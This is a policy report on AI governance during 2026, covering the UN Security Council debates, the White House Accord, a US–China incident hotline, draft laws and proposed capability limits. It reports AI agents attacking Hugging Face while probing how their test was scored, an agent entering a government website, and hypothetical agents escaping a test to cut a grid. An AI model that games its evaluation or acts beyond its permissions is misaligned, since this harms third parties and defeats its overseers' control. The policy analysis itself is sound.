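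Lack of understanding is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that may soon be wrong, but a much weaker reason to reject common methods of measurement, which would help governments understand the technology. Jack Clark argued from the same lack of understanding in 2023 that governments should invest in testing. The standards OpenAI proposed were also meant to be compatible with American leadership and did not require a global regulator, so Kratsios could have welcomed them without contradicting Trump.

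The US administration was willing to control AI itself. In June it had used export law to take two Anthropic models away from users worldwide. It wanted to keep that power rather than share it with an international body.

### The other permanent members

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He wanted countries to give equal importance to development and security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions as opposite. Their attitudes to international governance were opposite, but Fu's proposals were general enough that China could support them without accepting inspections of its labs.

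Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, said reducing the risks of AI meant first of all keeping it under human control. He wanted each state to decide on its own controls and said any international dialogue had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Such a process would give company chiefs no formal say and let any participating government block a decision.

Britain was the most welcoming to the executives. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the technology's founders were right to warn that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) calls for rigorous testing of frontier models and a system of assurance to show whether they are safe. Miliband wanted governments to be able to see what the companies were doing, and noted that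 the leading companies had already promised to allow this.

He also wanted stronger defences, arguing that people will misuse AI even if developers test every model. He said Britain would work towards a single set of global principles and standards and would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20, but the group cannot make binding rules. Miliband did not ask the Council for a resolution or mention licences in his speech.

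Barrot said AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, which is close to Amodei's definition of pacing. Barrot wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments also had to organise the use of a new technology to get its benefits and avoid the worst outcomes.

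The comparison with nuclear technology is only partly encouraging. Governments created the IAEA, but not until twelve years after nuclear weapons were first used, and the five permanent members kept their arsenals.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an elected member of the Council, said that developing countries should not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards that others had written. None of the four briefers had made this concern central to their requests, although Delangue came close. Her objection applies to OpenAI's plan in particular, because rich countries and a few others would draw up the standards first, and most of Africa would receive them already finished.

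### Which requests found support

The five permanent members answered some of the briefers' requests and passed over others.

| Request | Support among permanent members | Resistance among permanent members |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards for testing and safety | Britain wanted global principles and standards. France wanted rules agreed at the UN. | The United States rejected a global regulatory scheme. Russia wanted states to set their own controls. |
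| Slowing development to match safety | France said that capabilities and control must advance together. | The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. |
| Incident reporting and warning channels | Britain wanted more visibility into companies, and China wanted cross-border cooperation and emergency response. Neither clearly endorsed a shared reporting system. | None reported |
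| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | None reported | None reported |
| Licences for frontier AI | None reported | The United States, which opposed any global regulation |
| Open models | None reported | None reported |

The silence about biological weapons is surprising, because Amodei had chosen that request as one every country could support. Ministers may simply have arrived with prepared speeches and not responded to proposals they had just heard. But the silence does show that no permanent member was ready to adopt the idea, and a Council text needs a member to draft it.

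There is no sign that the Council adopted a resolution or statement. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the speed of AI development. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which he said would take time but was irreversible.

Incident reporting had the best prospects, partly because it did not depend on the Council. American and Chinese officials had already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Washington the next day.

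## September to December 2026: a new accord, a deal with China and drafts for a law

Within a week of the Security Council meeting, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and six American companies signed a set of safety promises at the White House. Neither step placed a legal duty on any lab. In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. At the end of the month, Amodei published five principles for a federal law, and OpenAI's leaders suggested that labs agree on limits to what their models can do.

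### Four layers of control

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" in the title to mean AI of every kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

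The text fills about a page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
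2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer is a clear response to the summer's incidents, because it covers training inside the company as well as release.

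The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A lab that planned to monitor one agent in a hundred could pass its audit by doing so. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, so they may fill this gap themselves.

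CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that administration officials set when they met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Some auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards for them to check. Huang has since resigned from Nvidia, so his successor will have to keep the promise Huang signed.

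Companies face no penalty for breaching the Accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, notes that no federal agency supervises compliance and that the government does not certify anyone. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The board committee would probably be the first to hear of a breach, and the companies did not promise to tell the government or the public.

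A company that lied to customers or investors about its audits could still be sued under other laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if one of them copied its Accord promises into its framework, those promises would become enforceable in California.

Outsiders could not easily see what the government was checking either. Under Trump's order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily submit models for federal review before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) shows that on 9 September advocates were still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White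 House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That puts the report due around 1 February, just after the Accord's second deadline.

### How the Accord differs from the promises of 2023

Compared with the July 2023 commitments, the Accord does more to check whether a company's safety system works, but it covers fewer subjects and promises the public less information.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | The Accord, September 2026 |
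|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mostly models more powerful than any then on the market | Frontier models in training and in use |
| Testing | Red-teaming, partly by outsiders | Continuous monitoring during training and deployment |
| Checks on the company | None | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Sharing information | Join or set up a forum on safety standards | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices |
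| Theft of model weights | Limit access and watch for insiders | Not among the four layers |
| Reports on new models | Published | Audit reports go to the board |
| Rewards for finding flaws, labelling of AI content, social harms, public benefit | One commitment on each | Not among the four layers |
| Test result that stops a release | None named | None named |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
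| How long it lasts | Until regulation covers the same issues | Companies are committed whether or not a law requires it |

The loss of public reporting matters most to anyone checking whether the companies keep their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories only because the companies had published evidence. Even if the audits under the Accord are perfect, researchers could have no public evidence to score.

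Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord. xAI, which had not made those commitments, did sign. This is a gain, because xAI had been one of the companies most reluctant to publish safety plans.

### A hotline without a definition

Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after Altman and Amodei addressed the Council. The American fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry also described the channel and the dialogue, but used the term "AI" rather than "SI". Neither government has published a fuller agreement.

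Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had proposed the system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before. He later described it as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, neither side had said publicly which incidents qualified, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

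The researcher Christopher LaRoche made the case for such a channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that if an AI agent accidentally got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, the government responsible would need a way to assure the other that it was not attacking. He thought a hotline was a step in the right direction, and cited the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. But he warned that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

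The US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and no federal law requires labs to report them. California's SB 53 gives labs 15 days to report incidents to the state, which would be far too long if Chinese officials had already found an intruder. A hotline between governments would work much better if the law required labs to report incidents quickly to their own government.

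On 26 September, Trump told journalists that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had talked mostly about its new name, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. He also said the United States would not slow down, and that he would rather not work more closely with China because America was so far ahead.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China opposed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but the governments have not published a list of them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that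 the meeting produced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is one official's account of a conversation, and he did not explain which actions are major. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi himself expressed a more general wish that AI "always remains under human control".

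There is no public sign that either side has used the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of technical information, and thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Twenty-two leaders ask for a new institution

Other governments had already asked for more on 21 September, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission.

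They wanted companies to test their models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The leaders also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could write standards, help check that countries were following them, and call governments together whenever an AI system passed an agreed level of capability. The institution would resemble the inspectorate OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023, although it would convene governments rather than restrict a model itself.

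The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The United States and China hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so most signatories have little authority over a leading lab. The European Commission is an exception because it can already fine American companies under the AI Act. It could do more by enforcing that law than by signing a statement.

Support for a new institution may also be shallow. On 2 September the G20's members, including Australia, Canada and Germany, had met in North Carolina and endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation by sector and discourage new regulatory agencies. Supporting a UN verification body is just about compatible with those principles, since it need not regulate AI within countries, but governments that signed both could still either back a new institution or oppose one.

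### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei set out what he wanted from Congress in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he was convinced that the industry had to slow down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists his five principles, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports most of what Anthropic says it has done voluntarily.

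| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a lab trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed organisations, with a government power to block release, training or internal use | Uses outside testers |
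| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access at every frontier company | Has begun working with them |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors | Waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without the required safeguards | Has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models |

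Amodei's June proposal mainly gave a regulator the power to keep models off the market. The second principle corrects this weakness: it would let a regulator intervene while a model was still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents were in July. The fifth principle goes further and would let the agency block a model for being too capable for its safeguards, without having to show that the model posed an imminent danger.

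The newest idea is the speed limit, which Amodei compares to a control rod that keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. A wait of a few weeks makes little difference when people do most of the research. Once AI does most of it, each model could help build a better one in less and less time, and the wait would set a minimum length for each round. Even if training became almost instantaneous, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day rule about 26.

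The waiting period would not limit how much a model could improve in each round. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), objected that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is right about the waiting period by itself. The fifth principle could limit the improvement in each round, but only if the agency set strict thresholds and had the expertise to enforce them.

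Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubted that any agency could. They argued that scientists do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approving models one by one could give companies "a stamp of approval" while they carried on dangerously. This is a serious objection to tests that certify a model as safe, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which provides time even if no one knows what is wrong with the model.

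Zvi Mowshowitz supported much of the plan but worried about enforcement. He pointed out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy, so a company determined to game a risk report probably could. He also thought the labs had not given embedded evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

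Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, saw the opposite danger and complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. His worry has a precedent, because the government forced Anthropic's models offline by private letter in June. Amodei's answer is that officials could block a model only through a defined administrative process.

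### Six weeks of restraint

In September David Sacks told Amodei that nothing prevented him from delaying Anthropic's next model. By the end of November Amodei had moved the start of its training from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. He called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

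The delay is a stronger signal than another essay, but it is hard to verify because a deliberate delay looks much like a missed deadline. One critic quoted by Hot Air said it was a missed deadline. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused it. The embedded evaluators could settle whether the delay was deliberate if Anthropic let them publish what they know about the schedule.

There was little sign that competitors would wait. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If a six-week delay sets Anthropic back and no competitor follows, the company will have shown why it wants a law.

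### The bill Anthropic had already circulated

Congress had received a different proposal from Anthropic six weeks earlier. On 16 October the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, which Politico had obtained. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and let registered evaluators assess them. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, provided the fee did not depend on the findings.

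The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension, and no other agency could halt a model on its own.

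By that standard, the government probably could not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It also could not have repeated the June order against Anthropic without going to court. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against arbitrary officials, and Anthropic had good reason to want it. But the draft did not include the power proposed in the November essay to block a model before the danger was imminent.

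The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In the essay, Amodei instead wanted a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

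In October, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. But after the essay, he said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the only federal bill it had supported did none of the sensible things Amodei was now recommending. As a test, he proposed that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

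Hot Air also carried a complaint that the draft would catch smaller firms because it defined frontier models by a threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models take. However, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework behind the draft applied only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill keeps that condition, it would cover few start-ups.

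### Limits that labs agree among themselves

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

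This resembles Amodei's fifth principle, since both plans tie safeguards to levels of capability, but they differ on who enforces them. Amodei wants an agency that can block a model, while Altman and Brockman began with an agreement among labs. Such an agreement would leave each lab tempted to cheat and might need the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested in September.

Any such limit needs a number, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For example, a model predicting the next three words of a sentence might give the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct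 word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would score 1.

The measure is attractive because it yields a single number, a lab can calculate it on any text with little computation, and it has tended to fall as models have become more capable. Labs could agree not to go below a certain figure on a shared set of texts without proven safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could deliberately lower the probability its model gives each correct word from 1/2 to 1/4 and spread the remainder thinly over thousands of other words. Perplexity would rise from 2 to 4, but the model would still rank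 the same words first.

Kaplan's other, more worrying objection is that a limit on text prediction would push labs towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so the gain would not count towards the limit. Reinforcement learning also rewards whatever earns a high score, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. A badly chosen limit could therefore encourage the training that most needs watching.

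Tests of specific dangerous abilities would be harder to evade in this way, though they are slower and more expensive and need constant updating. In the exchange, two rivals did at least discuss a measurable limit in public, with data, but they had not agreed on one by early December.

### A new Congress and a president who can veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena could force a company to hand over documents that the Accord doesn't require it to publish, so Congress can learn more about the labs even without passing a law.

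Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It said that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well, but that AI had decided few races. Members of Congress may therefore feel freer to vote for regulation, without feeling that voters elected them to pass it.

They have several texts to start from. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft released in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Senator Bernie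 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further by permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Any bill that has not passed by the time the old Congress ends will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A deal is most likely to fail over state law. Most of the industry wants Congress to override state rules, and Democrats have largely resisted this. Some of them might accept a strong federal standard, but a weak one would take away protections that California and New York already have.

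Any bill also needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. His remarks in November did not make clear whether he would sign one. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A bill that turned the Accord's audits into law might be compatible with the first remark, but one that let an agency block models, as Amodei wants, would be hard to reconcile with the second.

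### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress to act, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit asks a court to hold a lab responsible for harm that has already happened, which requires no licence, regulator or new federal law.

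In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley preferred lawsuits to a licensing agency, and Gary Marcus objected that lawsuits were slow. Both had a point. The court will have to consider what OpenAI should have foreseen and done, and its ruling could influence how every lab contains its agents. But the ruling may come after several more generations of models have been released.

Plaintiffs could also use the voluntary promises in lawsuits like this one. American courts often consider an industry's normal practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Now that six companies have promised to stop their models from hacking outside systems, and to have auditors check, a signatory will struggle to argue that such precautions are excessive. The Accord should matter more in future lawsuits than in this one, because it came after the July attack.

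### Whether promises lead to law

There is a good argument that voluntary steps prepare the way for binding rules. Companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and a year later California required the largest developers to do so. By then most of them had written one, which made the law cheaper to comply with and harder to oppose. The Accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If each signatory has an auditor, a safety team and a board committee by the end of January, they could hardly call a bill requiring all three unworkable. Embedded evaluators could also show lawmakers what kind of access works before they try to define it.

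The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later Congress had passed none. Instead the companies signed a second set of promises, which Trump presented as self-policing while he opposed robust regulation. Such promises reduce the pressure for a law, particularly after an alarming summer, because a government can cite them as evidence that it has acted. The companies have sometimes wanted that result, as OpenAI did when it asked for a purely voluntary federal framework in 2025.

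The deciding factor seems to have been whether a legislature was prepared to act without the industry's agreement. California, New York and the European Union were, although companies won concessions from all three. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The new Congress could test how far the others agree by drafting a short bill that makes the Accord's four layers compulsory and its audit reports public. The signatories have already said they will implement the four layers whether or not a law requires it, so their lobbyists would have to explain any objection to making them compulsory.

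## What the Council's meetings have produced, and why so little

The Security Council debated AI again two months after Sam Altman and Dario Amodei addressed it, and there is no sign that its members adopted a text on either occasion. Since July 2023 the Council has held seven formal meetings on AI or on new technologies with AI as a main example. These meetings have produced one presidential statement, about science in general. The most practical result so far is a group of experts that ten members set up in the autumn of 2026 without needing a vote.

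### Latvia's debate and the expert group

Latvia held the Council presidency for the first time in November 2026. Its ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, wanted the Council to pay more attention to AI and told reporters that the subject would stay on its agenda. But she said the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, which would have been the most ambitious use of its powers. Writing them remained the General Assembly's job, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

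The open debate on 24 November covered conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change, a much broader subject than September's. VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) reported that representatives of 85 states took part. The invited speakers were Microsoft vice-president Frederick Humphries, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a researcher from the International Peace Institute. President Edgars Rinkēvičs of Latvia, who chaired, wanted developers to test models before release, independent experts to evaluate them and governments to share information about incidents, according to the Latvian news site Mixnews. The lab chiefs had made similar requests in September.

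António Guterres argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held those industries to account, and he wanted the same for AI companies (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He also warned them that they might be legally responsible if their products contributed to violations of international law, Yeni Şafak reported.

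Greece, which held the Council presidency in October, and Latvia had meanwhile announced an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. Eight other Council members joined them, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The group is to study what new technology means for security and let members share expertise. Its first meeting was due in November, but it is not publicly clear whether it took place.

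In March, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) had proposed a group with the same name. The paper cited a group on protecting civilians that Britain started in 2009. Diplomats in that group hear from UN agencies, mainly before the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate, and can use what they learn in the negotiations. They do not negotiate texts in the group, so members have no text to block there.

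This explains how ten members could go ahead even though Russia doubts that AI in general belongs in the Council. But the group cannot commit the Council to anything, and it will last only as long as some members are willing to run it. Greece, one of its founders, leaves the Council when its two-year term ends on 31 December.

### A one-year deadline and a divided Assembly

The day before Latvia's debate, Guterres told a conference in Barbados that governments should develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He had asked for such a framework in September, but without the deadline. In New York on the day of the debate, he also repeated his July call for common baselines for frontier systems.

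Guterres wanted governments to use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue for this. The Dialogue does not meet again until May 2027, about halfway to the deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to press governments to meet the deadline.

A vote in the General Assembly that autumn suggested they will find it hard. The Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic questions before the full Assembly takes them up, approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*.

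The 13-point resolution calls for developing countries to have wider access to AI and for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, and it excludes military uses. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that Western countries objected most to the passages on sharing technology and supporting development, and accused them of trying to delay important decisions.

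That is Russia's account of its opponents' reasons. Western governments had let China's 2024 resolution pass without a vote, although it also mentioned transferring technology on mutually agreed terms, so they may have disliked Russia's sponsorship as much as the wording. Of the 178 delegations that took part, 79 supported Russia's text, which passed with 58 per cent because abstentions do not count in such votes. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

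### Seven meetings and one text

| Date | Presidency and subject | Invited speakers | Text adopted | Body created | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain: AI | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | None | None | Two members held an informal meeting on disinformation that December |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland: scientific developments | Four experts | Presidential statement on science | None | No regular reporting |
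| 19 December 2024 | United States: AI | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | None | None | No agreed procedure |
| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea: AI | Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, both academics | None | None | Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia issued a joint statement that December |
| 23 September 2026 | France: safety risks of advanced AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Yoshua Bengio | None known | None | France called it a first stage |
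| 29 October 2026 | Greece: new technology and security at sea | Fareed Zakaria (journalist), Michail Bletsas (Greece's cybersecurity authority) | None known | None | None known |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia: technology and resolving conflicts | Frederick Humphries (Microsoft), the Red Cross and the International Peace Institute | None known | None by the Council; ten members had announced the expert group | The group's first meeting was due that month |

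The October 2024 statement could have been more useful. According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, and mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Negotiators removed both passages. They also dropped a reference to anticipating the effects of science, and kept only the promise to take them into account. Members agreed that science mattered, but they did not agree to anything that would have given UN officials new work.

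Earlier, in 2021, Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity but gave up after finding that members disagreed about how international law applied and whether the Council would be interfering in the General Assembly's talks.

The Council's resolutions deal with AI only indirectly. Security Council Report has compiled passages about technology from 14 resolutions adopted between 2001 and 2025, on subjects such as drones, online disinformation and terrorists' use of the internet. None of the passages contains the words "artificial intelligence". The closest is in Resolution 2734 of June 2024, on sanctions against Islamic State and al-Qaida, in which the Council expresses concern about terrorists' use of "other new and emerging technologies". The compilation is preliminary, so it may be incomplete.

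Council members hear about AI in their regular work on terrorism. UN sanctions monitors reported that the Somali group al-Shabaab had used AI to translate its messages into several languages, and that Islamic State had experimented with AI-generated documents to get past identity checks. UN Press' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* reports that the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief warned the Council in a briefing that AI was helping extremists recruit children and young people. As of March 2026, the Council had adopted no sanctions aimed specifically at AI.

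### Five gaps

In *Aware but Unwired*, the NYU Center on International Cooperation lists five reasons why the Council's awareness of AI has not led to action:

1. **Expertise.** The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI. It hears whichever executives and professors the month's president invites. The new expert group could help with this.
2. **Particular conflicts.** Much of the Council's work concerns individual countries, but its discussions of them do not consistently cover AI. The passage on conflict reports that negotiators cut in 2024 would have helped.
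3. **Responsibility.** The Council's investigators and committees struggle to establish who is to blame when an attack involves AI.
4. **Article 39.** Members have not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace.
5. **The Council's own tools.** The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for tasks such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The Center thinks members may find it easiest to start with the Council's own tools, since doing so would not restrict anyone's weapons. For frontier labs, Article 39 matters most, because the Council must make a finding under that article before it can use its enforcement powers.

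That finding is a political judgement, and the Council has applied it to dangers other than war. In 2014 it found the Ebola outbreak in Africa to be a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it described the Covid-19 pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace. That wording comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and does not allow the Council to use its enforcement powers.

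The attack on Hugging Face would probably not count as a threat to the peace. One company's agents attacked another company, no government ordered it, nobody was hurt and it wound down within days. The case would be stronger if a lab's agents escaped from a test and shut down the electricity grid of a country already in a military stand-off with the lab's home state. If hospitals lost power and the country's government mobilised because it could not tell whether this was an accident or the start of an invasion, nine members could easily call that a threat to the peace. But if the lab were American or Chinese, its government could veto the finding and argue that the danger had ended when the company switched the agents off.

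The Council can also act under Article 34, which has a lower threshold. It lets the Council investigate any situation that "might lead to international friction", and the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website arguably created such a situation. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes under Chapter VI, though members rarely apply this rule.

Governments have been reluctant to use either article for cyberattacks. Security Council Report found that governments often write to the Council to complain of a cyberattack, but seldom invoke Article 39 or ask for a meeting. After Georgia reported a large attack in 2020, Council members discussed it in private, with no formal outcome.

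### Why members have agreed on so little

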